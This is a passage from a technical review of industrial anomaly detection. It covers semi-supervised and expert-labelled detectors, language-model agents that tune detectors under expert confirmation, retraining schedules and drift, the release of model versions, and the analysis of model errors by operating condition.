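A label can also change the detector itself. Deep SAD (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection), which Ruff and colleagues published in 2020, trains on a large amount of unlabelled data and a few labelled examples. Its neural network φ turns each stretch of data into a point, and training pulls normal data towards a fixed centre *c*. The distance from the centre, *d* = ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖, is the anomaly score. With *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled stretches, training minimises this loss:

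*L* = [1/(*n* + *m*)] Σᵢ *dᵢ*² + [η/(*n* + *m*)] Σⱼ (*dⱼ*²)^*yⱼ* + (λ/2)‖*W*‖²

The first sum covers the unlabelled data, which the method assumes is mostly normal. The second covers the labelled data, where *y* is +1 for normal and −1 for a fault, and η sets how much the labels count. The last term keeps the network's weights *W* small. For a labelled fault, the exponent −1 turns the squared distance into its reciprocal. A fault at distance 0.5 adds 4 to the second sum, but at distance 2 it adds 0.25, so training pushes faults away from the centre.

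The formula also shows that labelling a normal stretch as a fault does more harm than labelling a fault as normal. If η is 1, the loss treats a fault labelled as normal like an unlabelled stretch, so the model loses only the benefit of a correct label. A larger η makes this mistake more harmful. A normal stretch labelled as a fault is pushed outwards in proportion to 1/*d*³, while an unlabelled stretch is pulled inwards in proportion to *d*, so at a distance of 0.5 the push is 16 times as strong as the pull. The more typical the mislabelled stretch, the closer it lies to the centre and the harder it is pushed. Similar normal data may move outwards with it and cause false alerts.

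### Rules that label many points at once

An engineer can label a large amount of data with one rule. For example, a rule might label an hour as fouling if the valve is much further open than usual for that load and the cooling water is cold. Such a rule assigns no label where it does not apply, and several rules may contradict each other. Guo and colleagues combine the rules with Snorkel, a program that weights their outputs without using the true labels. Their system then trains a classifier only on the labels to which Snorkel assigns high confidence.

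They consider such rules hard to write for raw time series, so their software generates them. When a user labels one point, the software finds between 50 and 1,000 similar points, depending on the dataset, and applies the same label to the close matches. A wrong label can therefore spread to hundreds of other points. Votes from other rules may outweigh the mistake at those points, but not at the original point, where the system always keeps the human label.

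In this system, the user sees a segment with the model's predictions marked on it and corrects any errors they notice. The software then treats all the other readings in the segment as confirmed, so a fault that both the model and the user miss enters the training data labelled as normal and checked by a person.

### Editing stored examples

Some detectors compare new data with a store of normal examples, and an expert can correct them by editing the store, without retraining. *Expert Enhanced Dynamic Time Warping Based Anomaly Detection* (Kloska, Grmanova and Rozinajova, 2022) describes a detector that stores a typical normal series and a table of how other normal series stretch or shift in time relative to it. When the expert labels a new series, the software adds its pattern to the table if the label is normal and subtracts it if the label is anomalous. A wrong label changes the table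 by one series, and the opposite edit reverses the change if someone notices the mistake.

Kloska and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 heartbeat recordings, 100 of them abnormal. They used known answers in place of an expert's labels for the 84 recordings the model was least certain about. False alarms fell from 193 to 60, but the number of abnormal heartbeats detected also fell, from 22 to 17. In a plant, fewer false alerts may not make up for more missed faults. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 85.7%, but labelling every heartbeat normal would have given 90%. Of the 128 extra correct answers, 84 were the labels supplied in place of the expert's, and only 44 came from improvement in the model.

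Abbas and colleagues used a similar approach on images of manufactured parts and materials, again using known answers in place of human reviewers. Their detector, PatchCore, divides each image into 784 patches and compares them with a memory bank of patches from normal images. A patch's score is its average distance to the nine nearest patches in the bank, and the image's score is its highest patch score. When a reviewer marks a false alert as normal, the software adds patches from that image to the bank, but only those that differ enough from the patches already there.

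Abbas and colleagues began with banks built from just ten normal images, as on a new production line. They measured the chance that a defective image scores higher than a normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), using images that played no part in the corrections:

| Category | Ten images | After corrections | Reviews | Full training set, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 42 | 0.900 |
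| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 44 | 0.877 |
| Grid | 0.681 | 0.719 | 37 | 0.866 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 80 | 0.940 |

Corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. Fully trained banks had less room to improve. Without the filter, corrections improved four categories and made four worse. With the filter, the same four improved and only the grid images were still significantly worse. Accuracy on the reviewed images rose even in the categories that got worse, so a plant should always test corrections on data that nobody has corrected.

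Nearly all the benefit came from correcting false alerts. Removing stored patches that resembled a missed defect did not help in the toothbrush category, where Abbas and colleagues tested this step separately. Adding a second bank of known defects made results much worse in two of the three categories where they tried it.

Asking about the most uncertain images gave no better final result than asking about random ones in any category, although it reached that result faster for metal nuts. Abbas and colleagues explain that the order made little difference because each edit affects the scores of all images and the reviews eventually covered nearly every error. The order may matter more in a plant where experts can label only a small part of the archive.

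The review counts are probably lower than they would be in real use. The simulation showed the reviewer only images that the detector had misclassified, which was possible only because the correct labels were already known. A real reviewer would also have to check the correct alerts, and would not know which unflagged images contained a missed defect.

One wrong label does the most damage when the bank is small. If a reviewer marks a defective image as normal, up to 784 patches enter the bank. That is about 6.5% of a full bank of 12,000 patches, but ten times the size of a starting bank of 78. The filter offers little protection, because the patches that show the defect are likely to be the ones that differ most from normal. The method also works only for detectors with a store to edit, which an autoencoder like the one at Boxberg does not have.

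### MTV and Sintel

Liu and colleagues designed MTV with six experts from a satellite company. Three energy company engineers who analyse wind turbine and pipeline data also tried it and gave feedback. The satellite team could watch only a few hundred of each spacecraft's roughly 37,000 signals, and most of the team's 20 or so alarms a day were false.

In MTV, an unsupervised detector first scans the archive. The expert chooses a group of signals and sees them stacked on a common timeline with the suspicious stretches highlighted. Selecting a stretch opens a close-up of the measured signal, the model's version of it and the error between them. A side panel shows daily, monthly and yearly cycles, similar stretches and colleagues' comments. The expert can add an event that the detector missed, write a comment and choose one of six tags.

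Three of the tags give the next step: "investigate", "postpone" and "do not investigate". The other three record a judgement: "normal", "problem" and "previously seen". Only the judgement tags are used in retraining, so an event still under discussion does not become a label. However, experts can use an event tagged "do not investigate" to suppress similar alerts, even though the tag may only mean that nobody was interested.

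The six satellite experts had 24 hours to analyse four groups of real signals using MTV. The detector flagged 146 events, and the experts added 45. In one case, an expert tagged a strange temperature reading "investigate". A second expert suspected that the software had filled a gap in the data with the last known value, and a third confirmed this and changed the tag to "normal". At the end, 21% of events were still marked "investigate" because the experts could not easily explain them. Liu and colleagues recommend the tool for low- or medium-risk decisions that can take at least a few hours, so it suits an engineer at a desk better than an operator on shift.

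They also asked 25 people without such duties to annotate share prices. Two volunteers with stock-market experience judged 61 of the 65 tags valid. This suggests the interface is easy to learn, but not that people can label plant faults without knowing the plant.

*Sintel* (Alnegheimish, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines the same kind of interface with a library of detectors and a database that keeps every event and its annotations. Six satellite experts tagged 110 events in 16 signals. They judged about 58 normal, confirmed 11 anomalies and added six events by hand. The rest needed further investigation. Elsewhere the paper reports that the detector missed 27 events. Some of these, such as a lunar eclipse, looked normal in the data, but the experts wanted them recorded. If such labels are typical, a model receives about five examples of normal behaviour for every confirmed anomaly.

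Neither study measured whether the experts' labels improved a detector. Both instead ran a simulation in which a program used the known answers to label two events per round. The model trained on these labels started worse than the unsupervised detectors and overtook them only after enough rounds, some of which brought no improvement.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of labels from real users. A mobile app team labelled data from its own monitoring system, which covered 861 series. Average precision levelled off after 25 rounds at about three times that of the unsupervised model. But the test labels came from the same team's later rounds, and the team saw the model's predictions while labelling. The result therefore shows how well the model matched the team's judgement, which the predictions may have influenced.

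### AEGIS

In the systems above, data scientists set up the detector. *AEGIS* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to language-model agents. One agent chooses settings for a Deep SAD detector, such as the size of the network, and sends them to a tool that trains and tests the detector. The agent then adjusts the settings based on the results and tries again. Wrong labels in the test data will mislead this search too.

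Once the detector is running, its alerts appear in a chat window, where the expert can ask which signals contributed most to an alert. The expert can supply labels in two ways. The first is a labelling screen that shows the most uncertain samples. The software finds these by running the network several times with different parts randomly switched off and comparing the scores. The second is to type a rule into the chat. The agent finds the matching samples and changes their labels after the expert confirms.

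Kim and colleagues give the example of labelling every sample with an ambient temperature above 35 as an anomaly. One sentence like this could label a whole summer of normal operation as faulty. The main protection is the confirmation step, which would work better if the expert saw how many samples the rule affects and a few plots of them. The paper describes the design but gives no test results, so it is not yet known whether experts would catch such mistakes or whether the agents build better detectors than people do.

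AEGIS also warns the expert when the share of anomalies becomes unusually high, runs statistical tests for a shift in the data and recommends whether to rebuild the model. The agent rebuilds it only when the expert asks. Before asking, the expert has to decide whether the new data show a healthy plant in hotter weather or a fault.

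## How a model is retrained on chosen periods

A plant that retrains a model every month may use only the last month of data or everything since the plant opened. This choice determines which behaviour the model will treat as normal. Retraining more often only lets the model adapt to a change sooner. A bad choice of data can leave the plant with a worse model than if it had never retrained, yet people often discuss only how often to retrain.

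### What changes in a plant

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. *Data drift* is a change in the model's inputs, such as warmer cooling water in summer. *Concept drift* is a change in how the inputs relate to the result, as when an ageing catalyst yields less product at the same temperature and pressure. Either kind can be sudden or gradual, and one event can cause both kinds.

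| Change | Usual pace | Effect on the data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor ageing | Gradual | Readings move away from the true value | Recalibrate the sensor, then train on later data |
| Catalyst decay | Gradual | The same conditions yield less product | Update the soft sensor with recent laboratory results |
| New feed | Sudden | Inputs shift, and often product quality too | Add data from the new feed, and keep the old data if that feed may return |
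| Repair | Sudden | Flows, pressures or temperatures settle at new values | Train on data from after the repair |
| Season | Recurring | Air and water temperatures rise and fall | Train on at least one full year |

Retraining is the wrong first response to an ageing sensor, because the model would learn the sensor's error, but it may be the only response after equipment is repaired. EPRI (2003), the US electricity industry's research institute, gives an example in its guidelines on monitoring instruments at nuclear plants. After a crew repaired the impeller of a reactor coolant pump, the measured flow rose from about 78% to 84% of the instrument's range. The model could not produce estimates much beyond its training data, so its estimates stayed at the old upper limit and it flagged the healthy pump as faulty.

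### What should start a retraining

The simplest trigger for retraining is a fixed schedule. Gao and colleagues tested several schedules on five years of data, about 1,200 batches, from a chemical product for semiconductor makers. Their model predicts the quality of each batch from tests on the raw materials. They compared no retraining with retraining at intervals from every 100 batches (about seven months) down to every five (about ten days). At each interval, they trained the model either on the latest 100 batches or on a growing history of batches.

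During those years, a supplier moved production to another site, which suddenly changed the raw material. Retraining every five batches then roughly halved the number of mediocre predictions, those with errors between a quarter and a half of the width of the product's control limits. The growing history and the 100-batch window worked about equally well. Under gradual drift, the growing history reduced mediocre predictions by 5 to 15% at every retraining interval. The 100-batch window gave erratic results, and when the model was retrained only every 100 batches, some kinds of error rose to as much as 140% of their level without retraining.

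The benefit for the largest errors is less clear. Gao and colleagues report that retraining reduced them by about 80% in one comparison, but by only 25 to 30% after the sudden change in their wider benchmark. They still recommend retraining every five batches, which is feasible because a quality test after every batch provides correct answers for the model to learn from. A fault detector that trains on unlabelled data has no correct answers to check its results against.

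A drift test compares recent data with the training data and triggers retraining when they differ enough. It can work without labels, but it cannot distinguish a new feed from a leak, and it may trigger retraining for changes that hardly affect accuracy. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared this approach with monthly retraining outside process plants, on models that forecast computer capacity. Using the drift test took less time for updates than retraining monthly, and in most cases accuracy hardly changed.

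Measured error is a more direct trigger for retraining, if the true values arrive soon enough. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining a soft sensor when a monitored measure stays above its limit for several consecutive periods, so that one bad laboratory sample does not trigger retraining. *Learning, fast and slow* (2025) uses a control chart to set the limit from the usual amount of error. When the error passes that limit, the method checks whether the plant is in an operating region the model was trained on. If the region is new, the model probably lacks data for it. If the region is familiar, the plant or a sensor may have changed, and an engineer should find the cause before anyone retrains the model.

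Waiting for a serious error before retraining can be expensive. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) concerns a gas-separation process that can take many cycles to settle after a disturbance. Its retraining trigger adds up each cycle's unfavourable deviation from a reference value. Favourable deviations do not reduce the total. Retraining starts when the total reaches a limit, ideally before the plant violates a product or operating constraint.

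An expert can act even earlier when the plant has planned the change. If a crew is scheduled to replace a pump, the expert can expect the data to shift and needn't wait for a statistical test to detect it. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends scheduling retraining around such changes and suspending the detector's decisions until it has learned the new normal behaviour. During the suspension, the plant has to rely on its ordinary alarms and the operators' checks.

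Expert feedback can also reveal unplanned changes. *A scalable machine learning system for anomaly detection in manufacturing* (Schlegl, 2023) describes a system for screw-tightening in the car industry that warns data scientists when a model flags too many anomalies, when experts mark too many of them as uninteresting, or when an expert reports the model directly. However, a spreading fault also produces more alerts, so Portnoy, Melendez and colleagues (2016), in *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection*, update their detector only if false alarms have increased and the plant is known to be free of faults.

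For a fault detector, it is probably safest if scheduled dates, drift tests and errors trigger a review, and an expert then decides whether to retrain. A soft sensor with regular laboratory results can update more automatically.

### How a detector learns a fault as normal

Suppose fouling in a heat exchanger raises a temperature by 0.1 °C a day and no controller corrects it. A detector uses the average of its training data as its baseline and sends an alert when the temperature is 3 °C above that baseline. If the detector was trained on data from the clean exchanger and is never retrained, it sends an alert after 30 days.

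Another model retrains every week on the last 30 days of data. Once the fouling has lasted 30 days, the average equals the temperature of 15 days ago, so the current temperature is 1.5 °C above the baseline just after retraining. It rises another 0.7 °C before the next retraining, which brings the gap to 2.2 °C. Retraining then raises the baseline and the gap shrinks again. After 100 days, the exchanger is 10 °C too warm and the model has never sent an alert.

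For a steady rise, the largest gap is:

gap = *r* × (*W*/2 + *R*)

Here *r* is the daily rise, *W* is the length of the training window in days, and *R* is the number of days between retrainings. The formula shows why the interval and the history need to be chosen together:

| Training data | Retraining | Largest gap | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exchanger | Never | Keeps growing | Day 30 |
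| Last 30 days | Every week | 2.2 °C | Never |
| Last 30 days | Every 30 days | 4.5 °C | Day 30 to 45, depending on the retraining date |
| Last 60 days | Every week | 3.7 °C | About day 40 |

With a 30-day window and weekly retraining, the detector misses any steady rise slower than about 0.14 °C a day, however long it lasts. Daily retraining raises that limit to about 0.19 °C a day, so a model that is updated more often can be worse at detecting a slow fault.

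This risk applies to established methods. *Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA* (Wang, Kruger and Irwin, 2005) describes a detector that updates the average and variance of each process variable as its window moves. This prevents false alerts when the plant ages normally, but the detector adjusts to a rising temperature in the same way whether the cause is the season or fouling.

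Asking an engineer to approve each new week of data only partly solves the problem. Each week is just 0.7 °C warmer than the last, so the engineer could reasonably approve every one. The engineer should instead compare the new data with a period soon after the last cleaning, at a similar load and cooling-water temperature. The plant can also run a fixed model of the clean exchanger beside the updated one. If only the fixed model sends an alert, someone should check whether the cause is the weather or the exchanger.

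### Choosing the training periods

EPRI's project built dozens of models for hundreds of sensors at nuclear plants and rarely found significant sensor drift or failure. Alerts often came from operating states that the training data did not cover adequately. Brower-Sinning's *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* describes a similar weakness in software that simply refits an old model to new data. Such software does not establish why the model was failing or how to combine the old data with the new.

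An expert can begin by listing the conditions that the model must recognise, such as each load, feed, product grade and season. The list also includes combinations of equipment. A system with three pumps, at least one of which is always running, has seven possible combinations, even before counting differences in pump speed. Some conditions appear only at certain times. In one of EPRI's examples, the flow in a reactor system was almost constant until the end of the fuel cycle, when the reactor gradually lost power. A model trained only on the earlier months would report this normal decline as a fault.

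The expert then removes sensor outages and known faults, using the labels and their start and end dates to find the faults. A sensor may work while the archive stores the same value for months. EPRI shows one signal that was frozen this way for almost a year. If the data scientist leaves such a period in the training data, the model learns that a constant reading is normal.

A badly calibrated sensor is harder to spot because its readings still move with the process. At one plant, a steam-flow sensor was reading too low when the model was trained on its data. After technicians recalibrated the sensor, the model flagged it as faulty. EPRI's remedy was to retrain the model only on data from after the recalibration. Adding the new data to the old would have taught the model to treat both correct and incorrect readings as normal.

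Rare conditions need more judgement. One of EPRI's examples is a pump that stopped for only two days in 18 months. Its bearing temperature is usually about 66 °C when it runs and falls to about 24 °C when it stops. The stop is normal, but two days provide little training data, and a single model may confuse the two states. The plant can train a separate model for the stopped pump if it has enough data, or switch off fault detection during the stop.

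Start-ups, cleaning cycles and other states that are expected to recur generally belong in the training data, even if they are rare. EPRI recommends leaving out a brief, unexplained dip that happened only once. The model may send an alert if the dip recurs, but that is better than making the model less sensitive to real faults.

Retraining a model on a new operating condition can also make it worse at recognising an old one. If a plant changes to a second product grade and retrains the model only on the new data, the model may no longer recognise the first grade when it returns. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) modifies principal component analysis so that the model keeps part of what it learned about earlier operating modes. A simpler option is to store a few approved periods from every condition and include them in each retraining.

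Some software requires an expert's approval before it updates the model. In *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024), the model extends its description of normal behaviour only with periods that the operator has labelled normal. This prevents updates without the operator's knowledge, though an operator can still mistake a slowly developing fault for normal behaviour and approve it.

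### Moving windows and just-in-time models for soft sensors

*Adaptive Soft Sensor Model Using Online Support Vector Regression* describes three common ways to keep a soft sensor accurate:

- A *moving-window* model trains on the most recent samples. When a new laboratory result arrives, the oldest sample drops out.
- A *just-in-time* model searches the whole archive for samples similar to the current readings and trains a small model on those.
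- A *time-difference* model estimates how much the property has changed from how much the readings have changed. If a sensor always reads 2 °C too high, the error cancels out.

A moving window suits catalyst decay, because recent samples reflect the catalyst's present state. It works less well when a plant returns to a product grade it last made six months ago, because those samples have left the window. A just-in-time model can retrieve them. But if the catalyst has decayed since then, similar readings no longer indicate the same product quality, and the old samples will make the model's predictions less accurate. *Ensemble Locally-Weighted Partial Least Squares Model and Its Application to Industrial Plants* concludes that no single approach suits every kind of drift.

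*An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) found that a fixed-length window could not handle abrupt drift in data from a debutanizer, a distillation column that separates butane from heavier products. Urhan and Alakent, in *Integrating adaptive moving window and just-in-time learning paradigms for soft-sensor design*, therefore combine a just-in-time model with a window that changes length when the data drift. A Boğaziçi University thesis, *İstatistiksel Öğrenme Yöntemlerini Kullanarak Kimyasal Süreçlerde Hesapsal Sensör Tasarımı*, tested several such methods on synthetic and real data. Variable windows improved the predictions, and a combination of moving-window and just-in-time models predicted best.

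The right window length depends on the process. Gao and colleagues tried windows of 25, 50, 100 and 200 batches and found no significant improvement beyond 100. At that plant, 100 batches span about seven months. In a unit with three laboratory samples a day, 100 samples would span about five weeks. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) points out that a moving window works only if the laboratory keeps supplying reference measurements. A plant that installs a soft sensor so that it can stop sampling will have no new measurements to update it with.

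Some plants cannot easily change a model because they would have to validate it again. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the original soft sensor unchanged and corrects its output. At the start of each operating period, a language model processes the shift logs and maintenance records and infers what has probably changed, such as a sensor offset or the feed. The software combines this inference with process signals and any laboratory results to calculate a limited correction. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, the software reduces the correction or uses the original estimate.

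Zong and colleagues tested the method on a mineral-thickening process and simulated penicillin production. It reduced the average error by more than 20% in the main tests with changed conditions. The method depends on usable records and assumes that the main operating condition does not change often within one period.

### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining takes up experts' time and creates a risk that the new version will be worse. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, weigh this cost against the cost of errors from an outdated model. If the costs stay constant, the total over *T* periods is:

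*C* = *eN*(α*k* + Σₜ *pₜ*), where α = *c*/(*eN*)

Here *k* is the number of retrainings, *c* is the cost of each one, *N* is the number of predictions per period and *e* is the cost of a wrong prediction. The error rate in period *t* is *pₜ*, and α is the cost of retraining relative to the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

Suppose a model makes 720 predictions a month, each error costs €20 and retraining costs €5,000. Then α is about 0.35. If a new version would reduce the error rate from 10% to 5%, it would save €720 a month and take about seven months to pay for itself. If the plant plans to change its feed in three months, it should probably wait to retrain.

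The paper also derives an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile:

*k* ≤ *T* − √(α/*L*)

*L* is the largest difference in error rate between consecutive model versions on the same data. If α is 0.35, the horizon is 12 months and *L* is 0.002, the limit is below zero, so the plant should not retrain that year.

In practice, nobody knows the future error rates, so Regol and colleagues forecast them with a method called UPF. It fits a simple regression to the errors of a few past models on later data, and predicts error from the model's age, the dates and the amount of drift. Each forecast is a range of likely errors. The method then estimates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the old model, and chooses the option with the lower 95th-percentile cost, which is a pessimistic estimate. This gave a lower cost than using the median on five of the six datasets where they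 compared the two.

They tested UPF on seven datasets, none from a process plant. The main rivals were drift tests and CARA, an earlier method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that also weighs the cost of retraining against that of an outdated model. The table gives a combined cost over a range of retraining prices, where lower is better. For CARA and the drift tests, it shows the best of several variants:

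| Dataset | UPF | CARA | Drift test | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.810 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.635 | 2.230 |
| Business reviews | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1298 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Wildlife images | 3.050 | 3.753 | 3.737 | 2.497 |
| Synthetic, changing inputs | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.389 | 0.372 |
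| Synthetic, changing relationship | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.063 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six datasets and CARA on one, but on four of the seven their costs differed by 0.5% or less. UPF's advantage was largest on the wildlife images. When retraining had a low cost, UPF still fell far short of the best possible schedule. On the electricity data with α at 0.1, that schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83% accuracy, while UPF retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%.

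The method would suit a soft sensor or a quality model better than a fault detector. A plant with two faults a year has too few to measure a monthly rate of missed faults. The experiments also counted every error equally, although a missed leak may cost thousands of times as much as a false alert. The formula is still useful because plant staff have to estimate the costs of retraining and errors to use it.

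### Testing and releasing the new version

Data scientists often test a model on randomly chosen readings that they left out of training. In plant data, a reading from 10:01 is almost the same as one from 10:00, so the test is too easy. Data scientists should instead hold out whole periods, preferably later than the training data.

In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble trained three detectors to find blocked pump screens at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in the United States, using ten-day records from early 2014 and early 2018. All three did very well when the training and test records came from the same year. When the detectors were trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data, principal component analysis did worst, and an autoencoder recognised most healthy periods but had difficulty finding the faults. The third detector, which measures distance from a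 centre much as Deep SAD does, separated healthy periods from faults perfectly, but only after Ifeanyi and Coble adjusted its threshold. An engineer who does not yet know which new periods contain faults could not easily make the same adjustment. The 2018 test also contained only four faults.

The data scientist then runs the new version on archived faults and compares its alert times with those of the old version. For gradual faults, the replay should include the retraining schedule. In the fouling example, a model trained only on the clean exchanger would pass the test by sending an alert on day 30. Only a replay with retraining every seven days would show that the baseline shifts as fouling builds up.

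Next, the old and new versions run side by side on the same live data, while operators continue to see alerts only from the old one. A process engineer reviews the cases where the two disagree. A month of this can show whether the new version sends too many false alerts, but it provides little evidence about missed faults. Even a plant with 12 faults a year would have only about one during the trial on average, so the trial cannot replace the replay.

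A new model version should go through the plant's existing management of change procedure, in which the responsible people review a modification before anyone makes it. EPRI recommends a formal review of every model change and counts the signals, settings and training data as part of the model. A new threshold or a different training period therefore needs approval even if the software is the same. The record should name the approved file, its date and version, the settings and the training files. EPRI's sample procedure for periodic checks begins by confirming that the approved version is in use.

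To roll back to an earlier model, the plant needs everything that produced that model's alerts. Schlegl's system stores each model with its settings, training data and code version. It deactivates old versions without deleting them, so data scientists can reconstruct what was running on any date. The plant should decide in advance who may order a rollback and what would justify one, such as a missed fault or a set number of false alerts in a shift.

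However, the previous version may no longer be safe to use. After the impeller repair, for example, the old model would again flag the healthy pump as faulty. In such a case, the plant should switch the detector off and rely on its ordinary alarms until a corrected version is ready.

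## How experts examine model errors against operating conditions

Before correcting a model, people have to find out when it goes wrong. Overall accuracy rarely shows this, because it mainly reflects the plant's most common operating conditions. A model can work well at full load all year and fail at every start-up, but start-ups take so few hours that these failures barely change its overall accuracy.

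In *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in which 10 of 1,000 samples are anomalous. A detector that labels every sample normal is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. Recall can also mislead when it is calculated over all conditions together. A detector that catches all nine faults at full load but misses the only one at low load still has a recall of 90%.

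### Plotting the residuals

The review starts with the *residual*, which is the measured value minus the value the model predicted:

*e*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*)

If a cooling-water valve is 55% open and the model predicted 40%, the residual is +15 percentage points. The engineer should keep the sign, because a valve is usually too far open for different reasons than it is too far closed. For a soft sensor, the measured value is the laboratory result, so there is only one residual per sample.

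The engineer first plots the residuals over time. A sudden step often coincides with a repair or a recalibration, a slow rise suggests fouling or an ageing sensor, and a daily cycle suggests an effect of the weather. The engineer then plots them against load, feed, ambient temperature and product grade. If the model works in every condition, the points form a level band around zero in each plot. If the band bends upwards below 60% load, for example, the engineer examines that range next.

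Operating conditions often occur together, which can mislead the reviewer. If a plant reduces its load mainly in summer, an error caused by hot weather will also appear in the plot against load. The reviewer can separate the two effects by comparing hot and cool days at the same load, if the archive contains both.

Next, the engineer divides the data by operating condition and counts the large errors in each group. Finally, they open the worst cases, read the shift log and maintenance records for those hours, and write down a cause. "Unknown" should be an allowed answer, as it is for labels.

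### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts the position of the cooling-water valve, and the engineer counts an error as large if it exceeds five percentage points. Over 100 days, the model makes a large error in 96 of 2,400 hours. It is right 96% of the time, which looks acceptable until the engineer splits the hours by condition:

| Condition | Hours | Hours with a large error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
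| Normal load, grade A | 1,700 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Normal load, grade B | 580 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Low load | 120 | 88 | 73% |
| All | 2,400 | 96 | 4% |

Low load accounts for 5% of the hours and 92% of the large errors.

However, the 120 low-load hours came from just three weekends of 40 hours each. The model was wrong throughout the first two weekends and for eight hours of the third. The readings within a weekend are so alike that they add little to one another. If ρ is the correlation between one hour's residual and the next, and it fades steadily with time, *n* hours contain about as much information on the average error as this number of independent hours:

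*n*ₑ = *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ at 0.95, the 120 hours carry about as much information as three independent hours. An engineer who treated all 120 as independent would estimate, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong in 65 to 81% of low-load hours. But two failed weekends out of three are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Recording the data every minute would turn 88 bad hours into 5,280 bad readings, but the data would still cover only three weekends.

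According to the shift log, the crew ran one cooling-water pump instead of two on the first two weekends. The water pressure was lower, so the valve had to open further to deliver the same flow. On the third weekend both pumps ran, and the errors occurred only while the load was falling. The main problem is therefore that the model does not receive the number of running pumps as an input. If the engineer had relied on the table alone and trained a separate low-load model, that model would not have distinguished between the two pump arrangements.

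Adding the pump status is the better remedy, but the archive contains just two weekends with only one pump running. Until it has more, the plant could switch the model off whenever a single pump is running.

### From pattern to remedy

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) sorts unexpected readings into four groups: a change in the process, a faulty instrument, data corrupted on the way to the archive, and undetermined. A review of model errors also has to consider faults in the labels and in the model itself:

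| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cluster at the edge of a labelled event | Wrong start or end date | Maintenance record and full trend | Correct the label |
| One reading departs while related readings stay normal | Sensor fault | Second instrument or calibration | Repair the sensor |
| Several signals freeze or disappear together | Data connection | Compare the archive with the control system | Repair the connection and exclude the period |
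| Errors follow the weather or the equipment in use | Missing input | Plot the residuals against that variable | Add the input |
| Errors fill one condition that has plenty of data | One model cannot fit both conditions | Train and test a model on that condition alone | Use a separate model |
| Errors fill one condition that has little data | Too few examples | Count separate periods, not readings | Switch the model off there and collect data |
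| Small, harmless changes cause alerts | Normal band too narrow | Compare with other normal periods | Widen the band |
| Related readings depart in a physically consistent way | Real process change | Inspect the equipment | Keep the alert and label the event |

Several of these remedies end in retraining, which should wait until the engineer knows the cause. Farber and colleagues report that nuclear plants currently switch the model off when power falls below a threshold. This prevents false alerts, but the model then misses any fault that develops at reduced power.

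### False alerts and missed faults in the Idaho studies

*Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants* attributes the false alerts that cause the backlog at nuclear plants mainly to very narrow bands of normal operation. They can also come from a model inadequate for the process or from missing inputs that would have explained the change.

The arithmetic of an anomaly score shows why a narrow band matters. Farber and colleagues divide each squared residual by the usual variance of that signal's residuals and add up the results:

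score = Σ *eᵢ*²/σᵢ²

Suppose the data scientist estimated σ for a bearing temperature during a very steady month and got 0.5 °C. An ordinary change that produces a residual of 2 °C then adds 16 to the score. If a longer period gives a σ of 2 °C, the same residual adds only 1. But a real fault that produces a 2 °C residual would also add only 1, so widening the band everywhere to suit one condition makes the detector less sensitive in all the others.

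The sparse-label study used Deep SAD to test whether a few labelled faults would help. The data came from a five-year simulation of masses connected by springs and dampers, with ten slowly developing faults. The researchers trained the detector on the first four years and held back the fifth, which contained only two faults.

With one mass, the detector found many of the faults without labels but also raised false alerts. As the researchers added labels, the scores of real faults rose and the false peaks shrank. With every training fault labelled, the detector found all ten faults. With three masses, two labels seemed to give worse results than none. The researchers suggest that a few labels could not represent the three places where a fault could occur. In a plant, labels for one kind of fault may therefore not help with another, and could even make detection worse.

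Even the fully labelled detector missed one fault in the three-mass system. The fault was about as severe as several others, but the masses barely moved while it lasted. The force from a spring is its stiffness times its displacement, so a change in stiffness has almost no effect when the displacement is near zero. The researchers compare this to a damaged pump motor whose vibration shrinks at low speed. Engineers should therefore group both missed faults and false alerts by operating condition, because a fault that is obvious at full load may be nearly invisible at low load.

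A second method in the study used the labels only to choose among features that the software had already calculated. In a simulated reactor, one feature reacted strongly to a brief fault but not at all to a lasting one, so an engineer who tested it only on brief faults would have approved it.

### How much data a new condition needs

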